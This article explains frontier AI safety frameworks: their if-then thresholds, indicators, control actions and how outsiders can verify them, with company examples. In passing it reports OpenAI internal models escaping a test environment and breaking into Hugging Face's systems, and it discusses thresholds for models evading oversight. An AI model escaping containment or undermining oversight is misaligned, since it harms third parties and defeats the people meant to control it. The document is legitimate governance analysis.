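# Threshold-triggered commitments in frontier AI safety frameworks and how outsiders can verify them

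## What threshold-triggered commitments are

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds the most capable AI models explains how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most of these documents cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced hacking, and highly autonomous models.

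A threshold-triggered commitment is a company's promise to take a specified action if a model becomes dangerous in a specified way. Most frameworks are built around these promises, which people in the field usually call if-then commitments. For example, a company might promise that once a model can talk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the company will not give the public access to it until that help is very hard to extract.

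In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave the standard reason for making this promise before the danger exists. People disagree sharply about whether AI models will soon be able to help terrorists build weapons, but they can still agree on what a company should do if models gain that ability. Those who expect the capability next year will expect the promise to produce real safeguards then, while those who expect it in fifty years, or never, will expect the promise to require little more than some testing. The promise also gives test designers something definite to test for and lets a company's security staff know what they must have ready, and roughly by when. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds that a company that does this work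 early is less likely to cut corners under commercial pressure when a release date is close.

One weakness of the argument is that two people who agree on the conditional can still disagree about whether its condition has been met, and the one who never expected it to be met then has a reason to read the wording closely. Companies can also rewrite the promise as the threshold gets closer. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and found that 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Language models did much of the coding and Zhu adjudicated, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain, but it stays at two thirds or more when any one company is left out. Karnofsky saw voluntary promises as prototypes for regulation and did not expect them to hold companies back from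 large commercial opportunities in the long run. He also thought them a poor fit for harms that build up over many small incidents, where there is no single event to prevent.

### The five links

A threshold-triggered commitment is an "if-then" statement. Keeping it requires an indicator, a threshold, a decision, an action, and evidence that reaches people outside the company. A model's help with a known biological weapon is a good example because eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) cover biological or CBRN threats in some form.

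The *indicator* is whatever the company measures. On Karnofsky's account, the ideal measurement would be an experiment in which determined people without relevant training get some money, basic equipment and the model, and try to produce and release the weapon. Their results would be compared with those of a group given everything except the model. Since nobody can run that experiment, evaluators can substitute a harmless pathogen that poses similar laboratory problems, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about biology, which is quick and inexpensive. When Karnofsky wrote, most tests were of the second kind. Because answering questions is easier than guiding someone through making a weapon, a model that does badly on these tests is probably no great help to a terrorist, but one that does well may or may not be. Even a bad result is reassuring only if the testers tried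 hard to get the model's best performance, which is known as elicitation.

The *threshold* is the level at which the promise takes effect. In Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI puts a model at its "High" level for biology and chemistry if the model can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means compared with the tools available in 2021. In Karnofsky's more numerical illustration, a model reaches the threshold if its advice would give a malicious actor with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months a better than 10 percent chance of success. A company still has to translate either description into test scores. Because tests are imprecise, it may leave a buffer and act when a model seems close to the threshold,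 before there is proof that the model has crossed it.

Someone has to decide whether a threshold has been met, a step that is easy to miss because the "if-then" wording doesn't mention it. Suppose that novices with the model get somewhat further than novices without it, but the trial is too small to be conclusive and two biologists read the results differently. A person or committee has to rule on whether this counts as meaningful assistance, and needs enough standing in the company for the ruling to hold up against pressure from people who want to release the model.

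The commitment then specifies an *action*. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Karnofsky's version is more demanding. The company may deploy the model only if a determined actor would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice out of it. It may not even store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) unless terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. Protections like these also need to be tested, usually by red teaming, in which a dedicated group tries to defeat them.

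Companies can do everything so far in private, so the chain also needs *evidence* for outsiders. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published by the companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists five components, from risk identification to risk governance, and none is disclosure as such. The Forum says only that firms should "consider" committing to share information about their assessments, as appropriate.

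Real frameworks often lack detail on these points. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had fuller documents than before, but that these documents sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, clear decision authority and independent audits. An earlier assessment of twelve frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), concluded that vague wording made it hard to tell whether companies had kept their commitments. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54 percent in that assessment, three times the median.

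### From the first policies to twelve frameworks

METR introduced the concept of threshold-triggered commitments in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September of that year. OpenAI followed in December with a version marked "Beta", and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024.

Later that month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined afterwards. The signatories agreed to publish frameworks and set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also agreed to explain how they had chosen those thresholds, with input from their home governments where appropriate, and what they would do if a model reached them. If no mitigation could keep a model's risk below the threshold, they promised not to develop or deploy it. Karnofsky's primer, published that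 September, stated the general form: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." He took the phrase "if-then commitments" from an earlier paper, but later writers tend to cite his version.

The original sixteen had to produce their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The deadline seems to have had an effect, since seven companies published their first framework that month, according to the dates in Zhu's collection. In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the other eight signatories had not done what they promised. METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six with no framework (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax,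 Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) and two, IBM and Samsung, that had published documents of a different kind.

Zhu's collection, completed in September 2026, still covers the same twelve companies, but many of the texts have changed. Six of the twelve companies issued new versions between January and July 2026, and Anthropic alone issued five. Some companies now keep a second document alongside the framework, such as the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic first published in December 2025, shortly before a California law on frontier AI took effect. Anyone who quotes a commitment therefore has to say which document and version it comes from.

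Not all twelve frameworks contain a full set of if-then commitments. In METR's tally of the December 2025 texts, nine had capability thresholds, which a company defines by what a model can do. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds, though Naver set conditions for halting deployment and NVIDIA for halting development.

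### Borrowed vocabulary

Campos and colleagues criticize the early frameworks for making little use of what other industries know about managing risk, and they propose a set of terms to help fix this. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a set of biology tasks. A *key control indicator* is a measure of how well the protections work, such as the share of misuse attempts that get through. A *risk tolerance* is the level of risk that the company must not exceed, ideally expressed as a probability of some stated harm per year. Once a company has set its risk tolerance and the key risk indicator score at which it will act, these determine the minimum standard its protections have to meet.

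Campos and colleagues model the quantitative part of their scheme on nuclear power and aviation, where engineers work through the sequences of failures that could end in an accident and estimate how likely each one is. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets an explicit tolerance of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No AI developer had stated a tolerance in comparable terms when they wrote. The scheme also borrows board-level risk committees and the idea of a risk culture, as the European Central Bank defines it, from banking and finance. These matter more for who decides than for what to measure.

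### What an outsider may have access to

Whether outsiders can check these links depends on which of five kinds of access the company gives them.

| Kind of access | What the outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Public documents | Read the framework, the reports that accompany a new model, and the company's announcements |
| Query access | Send inputs to a model and read its outputs, usually through an API, an interface for other people's software |
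| Query access with safeguards off | Do the same with a version of the model that lacks the usual protections against misuse |
| Model internals | Inspect the weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes as it works) and the details of training |
| Company records and staff | Read test results, logs and incident reports, interview employees, and see internal monitoring at work |

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) observes that most outside testing so far has gone through an API. Sometimes the testers get a "helpful-only" model, one without the training to refuse. In the biological example, if an ordinary model declines to answer a question about a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it is unable to answer or has been trained to refuse. A thief who obtained the weights could also undo the refusal training, so the company needs to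 know what the model can do without it.

Each kind of access in the table does not necessarily include those listed above it. For example, access to company records and staff does not include access to model internals. The weights can provide evidence of what a model can do, but not of whether the company ran its biology tests before or after the launch, who read the results, or whether somebody overruled the person who wanted to wait. Minutes and interviews can settle those matters, but even complete minutes would not show that a test had underestimated the model.

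So when someone asks whether a company kept its promise, it helps to ask which link they have in mind. To find out whether a model gives novices real help, an outsider needs to test it with the safeguards off, and may need its internals as well. To find out whether the company accepted the result and had the extra security in place on release day, the outsider needs logs, documents and people to talk to. The second inquiry does not require a copy of the weights, and a company with good reasons to guard its weights has not thereby given a reason to refuse it. (It may have other reasons. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators who work on a company's premises to come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident.)

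Evaluators have already had one kind of access without the other. In July and August 2026, evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating how the company's internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They could not query the model involved.

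## How indicators and thresholds are set

OpenAI promises to act once a model gives novices "meaningful" help with a weapon. This describes a danger, but OpenAI's testers still need to know what to measure and what result should worry them. Campos and colleagues propose a method that starts with the amount of harm society is willing to accept and works backward to a test score and a standard for the protections. No company follows the method in full, and they admit that nobody can yet carry it out rigorously. Still, it shows what a company would have to know to justify any particular threshold.

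### From tolerated harm to test score

The first step is to set a risk tolerance, ideally as a probability multiplied by a severity. Since the severity of many AI risks is hard to put a number on, Campos and colleagues accept for now a scenario in words with a probability attached. Their example is a chance of no more than 10 percent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. (As a real tolerance this would be remarkably generous, since it allows about one such event a decade.)

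They think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, as in aviation. Until then, companies should set their own, consult the public, and justify any large departure from what other industries accept. A company that declines to name a tolerance in effect accepts whatever risk remains after the protections it chose, and outsiders cannot tell how much that is.

Campos and colleagues compare the risk tolerance to a budget that a company can divide among the capabilities it wants to develop. A company that prioritizes coding might allocate much of the budget to the risk of AI-assisted hacking, leaving less for biological risks. So a threshold that looks reasonable for one danger may be too loose if the total risk from all dangers exceeds the tolerance.

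Second, the company maps the path to harm. It breaks a scenario into steps, such as finding a flaw in software, exploiting it, and getting malware into a firm's network, and estimates how likely an attacker is to get through each one with the model's help. Two established tools for this are event trees, which work forward from an initial failure, and fault trees, which work backward from an accident to its possible causes.

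Experts would do much of the estimating. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates separately and revise them after seeing what the others said. The organisers might ask which hacking task a model would have to master before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company rose by ten percentage points. A score on a benchmark made of such tasks would show how many the model solved, as an ordinary benchmark score does, but it would also represent an estimated change in what criminals can do.

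In the third step, the company sets thresholds in pairs. If a key risk indicator (KRI) reaches one level, a key control indicator (KCI) must reach another, and the company must pause development if it can't bring its protections to that level. Some KCIs concern theft of the model, and for these a company may have to use broad security levels because no continuous measure exists. Others concern misuse by customers. For these, a company could measure how often jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) succeed in testing, or how many jailbroken conversations it finds each month after release. Campos and colleagues also want KCIs for models that might cause harm autonomously, but as of early 2025 they knew of no process that could give strong assurance about such models.

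A KCI sums up the combined effect of many protections, so the company can decide how much protection it needs before choosing which filters to build.

Both kinds of indicator need to be measured repeatedly. People keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model, such as writing better prompts or connecting it to other software, so Campos and colleagues propose repeating the tests at fixed intervals and whenever training has used a certain amount of additional computing power. They also propose that companies watch for changes outside the model, such as criminals making more use of language models.

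In their fictional example of a complete pair, a company whose model reaches 60 percent on Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises, must maintain security level 3 to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year. The security level comes from a scale that RAND researchers created to rate how well a developer protects its model weights. The Cybench score is the KRI threshold, the security level is the KCI threshold, and the 1 percent annual chance of $500 million in damage is the tolerance.

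The fictional example is also incomplete. Security level 3 makes the weights harder to steal, but it does not stop a paying customer from using the model to break into a bank. A company would need a second KCI for that, and the two would have to share the same 1 percent.

### Why two of the three fix the third

Campos and colleagues state that when a company sets any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold, it determines the third. Simple arithmetic with invented numbers shows why.

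*Expected harmful events a year = attempts × success rate × share not blocked*

Suppose that twenty groups a year try to use a model to carry out a certain kind of attack, and that 0.5 percent of these attempts would succeed without any controls. The expected number of successful attacks would then be 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 a year. If the tolerance is 0.01 a year, or one a century, that is ten times too many, so the controls must block at least 90 percent of the attempts.

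If the next model is better and the success rate doubles to 1 percent, the expected number without controls rises to 0.2. The controls must then block 95 percent of attempts instead of 90, which means letting through half as many as before. If the success rate doubled again, they would have to block 97.5 percent.

The same equation can be solved for the other two quantities. If the company's best safeguards block 90 percent of attempts and it sees no way to improve them, the highest success rate it can allow is 0.5 percent, which becomes its capability threshold. Campos and colleagues think this is the usual situation with the most serious risks, because developers have few protections to choose from. If the company instead releases the better model with the old safeguards, it has accepted a risk of 0.02 events a year, or one every fifty years, whether or not anyone there calculated it.

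The company doesn't control the number of attempts. If forty groups try instead of twenty, the required blocking rate rises to 95 percent even though the model is the same. This is the reason to monitor the outside world as well as test scores, and it means a threshold can go out of date without anyone training a new model.

The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are hard to estimate. If experts can only place the success rate between 0.1 and 2.5 percent, which would be quite a narrow range for something that has never happened, the controls need to block anywhere from 50 to 98 percent of attempts. A company could pick a figure from that range to suit the safeguards it already has. The equation also assumes that every attempt is equally easy to block, but the attackers who get around the safeguards are probably the more capable ones, who are also more likely to succeed afterward. Finally,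 testers observe only a score on a set of tasks, which someone then has to convert into a success rate.

In a note to the Cybench example, Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such links between capabilities and risks remain hard to establish. They conclude that current methods can't rigorously show that meeting a KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. They attribute much of the difficulty to the second step, because the field still lacks a detailed understanding of how the harms would occur.

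I would be a mistake to infer that the method is useless until someone solves these problems.

Two people who disagree about whether a model is safe to release can use the equation to see whether they differ on how many people will try to cause harm, how much the model helps them, or how well the safeguards work. Each question needs different evidence.

### The thresholds companies have written

Company thresholds differ considerably from the Cybench example. The table covers four companies. The Anthropic entries follow Version 3.3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect on 26 May. The Google DeepMind entries follow Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April. The OpenAI and Meta entries use the wording of the versions that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed in 2025.

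| Company and threshold | What it measures | Number given? | Who measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI research | Whether AI has doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve | Yes, a factor of two | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, CB-1 and CB-2 | Help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) or novel ones (CB-2) | No | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, High (biology and chemistry) | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | No | OpenAI |
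| OpenAI, Critical (self-improvement) | Time taken to produce a new generation of model | Yes, a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability levels | Help with weapons, hacking or manipulation that adds expected harm "at severe scale"; acceleration or automation of AI research | No | Google, with outside experts "as needed" |
| Google DeepMind, tracked capability levels | Help with weapons that could cause significant but not severe harm; ability to evade oversight | No | Google, with outside experts "as needed" |
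| Meta | Whether a model would uniquely enable a listed threat scenario | No | Meta |

The only numbers in the table concern the speed of AI research, probably because a company can compare its current pace with its past pace but has no record of AI-assisted biological attacks to use as a baseline. Google gives another reason why research is easier to judge. Tests of a model's ability to help attackers have to allow for attackers who try harder than the testers did. But Google doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it can treat its own progress as evidence of what its models can do.

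Even so, the meaning of "twice as fast" is not obvious. In Version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic described the threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. The two could differ widely, since a researcher who writes code in half the time may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to run. In Version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of capability progress.

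OpenAI's threshold is further off and takes longer to detect. A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it produces an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3, two earlier OpenAI models, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. A company that relied on this measure alone would not know it had crossed the threshold until months after the acceleration began.

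Anthropic's threshold had its first real test in November 2026. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that Anthropic stated in a filing to the US securities regulator on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on observations of current models. In the documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing is about where the company's research is heading and the documentation is about a single model.

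That seems right, and it is better for a company to declare a threshold met too early than too late. But outsiders can't check an expectation as they could a test result. People with access to much of the same evidence also came to somewhat different conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed an early-warning threshold by then, though METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, based on her reading of the policy and of METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled (range about 1.3 to 3). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder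 of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Thresholds without numbers give a company more room to change what counts as reaching them. Anthropic's CB-2 level used to cover models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' policy documents, a model now reaches the level if it could functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification and says in its version log that the purpose is to track the threat of concern more closely. On its face, the new description is harder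 to meet, because a model could save an expert team months of work without being able to replace a world-leading specialist.

Google DeepMind's critical capability levels mark the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing about it. The company has added a lower tier, the tracked capability levels in Version 3.1 of its framework, which are meant to catch significant risks that arise earlier. One tracked level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other, for "stealth and situational awareness", applies to a model that can learn enough about its own circumstances, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Hacking and manipulation have no tracked level.

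Google also runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to each level, and sets alert thresholds meant to go off before the model reaches it. These are the closest thing in the framework to a KRI threshold, but the framework gives no values for them. The RAND-based security level that Google recommends for each critical capability level is close to a KCI. Google recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. For weapons, hacking and manipulation, it recommends "2+", which is level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* counts this as a stricter standard than before.

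The automation level shows that a threshold can be fairly definite without a number. It is met if the model can take over the work of every team at Google at a similar cost. It would be much harder to settle whether progress had accelerated "substantially".

In the version of its framework assessed in 2025, Meta started from outcomes it wanted to prevent and worked back to the capabilities that would make them possible. One outcome was a fully automated break-in at a large company with up-to-date defences, and the corresponding capability was reliably solving complex hacking challenges at a professional level. This resembles the second step of the method Campos and colleagues propose, but without the probabilities. Meta also asked whether a model would "uniquely" enable the scenario, so a dangerous model might not meet the threshold if attackers could already get the same help elsewhere.

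### How twelve frameworks scored

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI graded the twelve published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria taken from the proposals of Campos and colleagues. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and how they govern the whole process, with each of these four areas weighted equally. One or two researchers gave the first scores, from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, and two others checked them for consistency. The researchers gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will", and SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

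Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, OpenAI scored 33 percent, and Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied every competitor's best practice would have scored 54 percent overall, but only 39 percent in risk analysis, the area that includes tolerances and indicators. That was the lowest of the four areas, so companies that want better thresholds have less to copy from one another than they do in the other areas.

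The scores on indicators were especially low. Eight of the twelve companies got 10 percent or less for numeric KRI thresholds. OpenAI did better than most because of its self-improvement threshold. No company got more than 10 percent for numeric KCIs on deployment, which would be commitments such as keeping the jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. Google DeepMind got 50 percent for numeric KCIs on weight security because of the RAND levels, but only one other company scored above zero.

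The problem begins with setting a risk tolerance, for which every company scored below 25 percent. None expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. xAI named a level of harm, more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, and OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither said how likely such an event could be before the risk became unacceptable, such as one a decade or one a century. As one would expect without a clear tolerance, no company scored above 50 percent for showing that its thresholds and protections together kept the remaining risk within it.

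Some companies were more precise about when to test. Naver promised an evaluation every three months or whenever performance had increased sixfold, and Anthropic got full marks for setting its schedule by both calendar time and computing power. Companies appear more willing to commit to numbers for scheduling tests than for judging whether a model is dangerous.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the exact scores. Campos and Henry Papadatos helped write both the method and the study, so they were grading companies against a proposal they already favoured. A company that considers risk estimates premature loses marks for not publishing any. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24 percent. The researchers scored only whether a commitment was present, so a company could do well by publishing a precise threshold that was far too high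 to catch a dangerous model. But the main findings on indicators don't depend on fine judgments, since anyone can check the frameworks for the numbers.

By Zhu's count, six of the twelve companies have since issued new versions. SaferAI graded Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic comprehensively rewrote on 24 February 2026 and followed with three more versions by the end of May. Google DeepMind replaced its Version 3.0 with 3.1 in April. The scores therefore apply to the 2025 texts and not to the current ones. Google's new version still has no numbers in any of its capability thresholds.

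### Whether numbers are worth having

Companies could reply that they have good reason to leave numbers out. A threshold such as 60 percent on Cybench gives false precision if nobody knows how the score relates to actual harm. It may also be out of date within a year, because once models get nearly everything on a test right, the test is saturated and can no longer distinguish a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one. A company that promised to act at 60 percent may then have to act on a result that no longer means much.

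Anthropic's experience lends this some support. The first version of its policy required its tests to leave a safety buffer, so that they would give warning before a model trained with six times as much computing power became dangerous. When Anthropic reviewed its compliance in October 2024, it found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish such a buffer and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed one of its AI research thresholds, and wrote that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it responded by committing to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

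GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues, in discussing that month's rewrite, that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. Such honesty is arguably also better than a numerical threshold that everyone at the company expects to reinterpret when it is reached.

Nobody can tell when a company has crossed a vague threshold. In the same 2024 review, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The delay was trivial, but it was clearly a lapse because three months is a definite length of time. (Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing.) No one could show that Google was three days late in noticing that AI progress had accelerated "substantially", because the word doesn't specify an amount.

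A more serious case involves xAI, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. According to SaferAI, Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, and the final framework, released in August, no longer contained them. xAI may have decided that the tests were poor measures of danger. But outsiders can see that the change needs explaining only because the draft included numbers. Publishing a threshold also does little by itself if the company is free to remove it, as xAI was.

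Companies can answer much of the objection by setting a number for the risk they will tolerate, such as one event a century, which doesn't go out of date as a test score does. When a test saturates, the company can choose a harder one and explain why a certain score on it corresponds to the same level of risk. The explanation may be weak, for the reasons Campos and colleagues give, but other people can criticise it. Without a stated tolerance, an outsider who sees a company change its test can't easily tell whether it has updated its measurements or lowered its standards. Google, for example, may move an alert threshold if it judges that a model is still far from the critical level and that the risk remains acceptable. That could be sensible, but the thresholds have no published values, so outsiders wouldn't know about the change.

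A reader can't apply Anthropic's factor of two without knowing which period counts as normal progress, how to measure capabilities, and how to separate the contribution of AI from that of additional staff or computing power. The company also needs a rule for unclear results. If the best estimate is a doubling but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, two honest people can disagree about whether the company has crossed the threshold, even if the threshold is stated more precisely. Google's tracked level for stealth has no number, but it does have such a rule. A model reaches that level when Google "cannot rule out" the danger, so the company has to treat the threshold as met if the evidence is unclear.

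## What a crossed threshold obliges a company to do

When a company accepts that a model has reached a threshold, it must take the control action its framework attaches to that threshold. The actions in use fall into six types. In the table, the OpenAI phrases come from Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* and METR quote the other phrases from the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

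| Control action | What the company does | Example of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Securing the weights | Makes the model harder to steal, through encryption, access controls and audits | OpenAI, at High: "require security controls meeting High standard" |
| Safeguards against misuse | Trains the model to refuse, filters requests, monitors and bans users | Google DeepMind: measures that the company "may include" |
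| Limits on internal use | Restricts what its own staff and systems can do with the model | OpenAI, at High for hacking: safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" |
| Limits on release | Withholds the model, or offers some abilities only to vetted users | OpenAI, at High: no deployment until the risks are "sufficiently minimized" |
| Halting training | Stops building the model or its successors | Meta: "we will stop development" if it cannot mitigate the risk |
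| Withdrawing a model | Takes a released model out of use | xAI: "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" |

Securing a model's weights protects against theft, and misuse safeguards limit what customers can do with the model. Limits on internal use address harm the model could cause before anyone outside the company has used it, for example by breaking out of a test environment. OpenAI requires safeguards against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) at its High level for hacking, but not at its High levels for biology or self-improvement.

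Companies have written least about withdrawing a model after release. Anthropic mentioned this as a last resort in the version of its framework that SaferAI graded, and OpenAI's commitment to halt development doesn't cover models already on sale. A company that has published a model's weights can't withdraw it, since others may have kept copies.

### From a test result to an action

OpenAI's process starts with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI picks in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability level. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has reached the capability level, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study or red teaming by experts. It uses "holistic judgment"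 over all the evidence, so a high score doesn't decide the matter by itself.

If the model is at the High level, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the planned release could cause severe harm, match each with safeguards, and assess how much risk remains. For misuse risks, they can argue that users won't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will stop those who do before harm becomes unacceptable, or that only trustworthy people have access. The advisory group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If it is confident they do, it can "recommend deployment", and OpenAI's leadership can "approve or reject" the recommendation.

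OpenAI must have the safeguards in place before it deploys the model, but how good they must be is a matter of judgment. OpenAI commits to choosing a measure and an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, in effect a key control indicator, but it doesn't promise to publish the thresholds. It also says its examples of safeguards are not a "definitive checklist". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of Version 2, objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

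OpenAI's wording is much stronger at the Critical level, where the company must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. It must also have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how the High level works in practice. OpenAI's safety report for the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), gives the results of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on three of them. One of the three was a set of sixty multiple-choice questions about hands-on problems in making biological threats, with a threshold of 80 percent. Astra answered only 63 percent correctly, but OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90 percent.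 OpenAI also suspected that two of the three tests had become too easy to be informative. It decided to treat Astra as High in biology "precautionarily", but said that further laboratory studies might change its mind.

### Acting without proof

OpenAI was using a precautionary trigger, which requires a company to act when it can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, even if it hasn't shown that the model has. The choice of trigger matters most when tests are poor. Weak tests delay safeguards if the company must first prove that the model has crossed the threshold, but bring them forward under a precautionary trigger. A company that finds those safeguards burdensome then has a reason to improve its tests.

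Anthropic set the best-known precedent in May 2025. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, then in force, linked each capability threshold to "Required Safeguards", the protections a model needed once it reached that threshold. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections instead of ASL-2 protections. If Anthropic couldn't provide them at once, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" and, if necessary, pause the training of more capable models.

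On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, although it had not established that the model needed them. It had ruled out that need for every earlier model but could not do so for this one. To make the weights harder to steal, Anthropic introduced more than a hundred security controls, including limits on how quickly data could leave the systems where it stored the weights. To prevent misuse, it added filters that detected requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and left most other uses unaffected. Anthropic did rule out that the model needed ASL-4, the next level of protection.

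The episode counts in favour of if-then commitments, because an uncertain test result led to safeguards on the day of release. But it was a fairly easy case. Anthropic had already built the protections, they affected a small share of its customers' requests, and it could release the model on schedule. A company has much more to lose if crossing a threshold requires it to stop training. A precautionary finding can also leave outsiders unsure what the company believes. "We are treating the model as High" may mean that the model is almost certainly dangerous or that nobody has a good enough test.

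### How the wording loosens the duty

A framework can contain a halting clause that commits the company to very little. METR counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, but five of those companies (Google DeepMind, Magic, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA) scored 25 percent or less on SaferAI's criterion of stopping development when the required protections are out of reach. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored 50 percent, and the other three companies SaferAI graded scored 25 percent or less.

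Even the four leading clauses have gaps. OpenAI's doesn't cover models already on sale. Anthropic's was firmer about training than about deployment. Meta's applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. xAI wrote that it "may" shut a system down temporarily if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", so it could leave the system running without breaking any promise.

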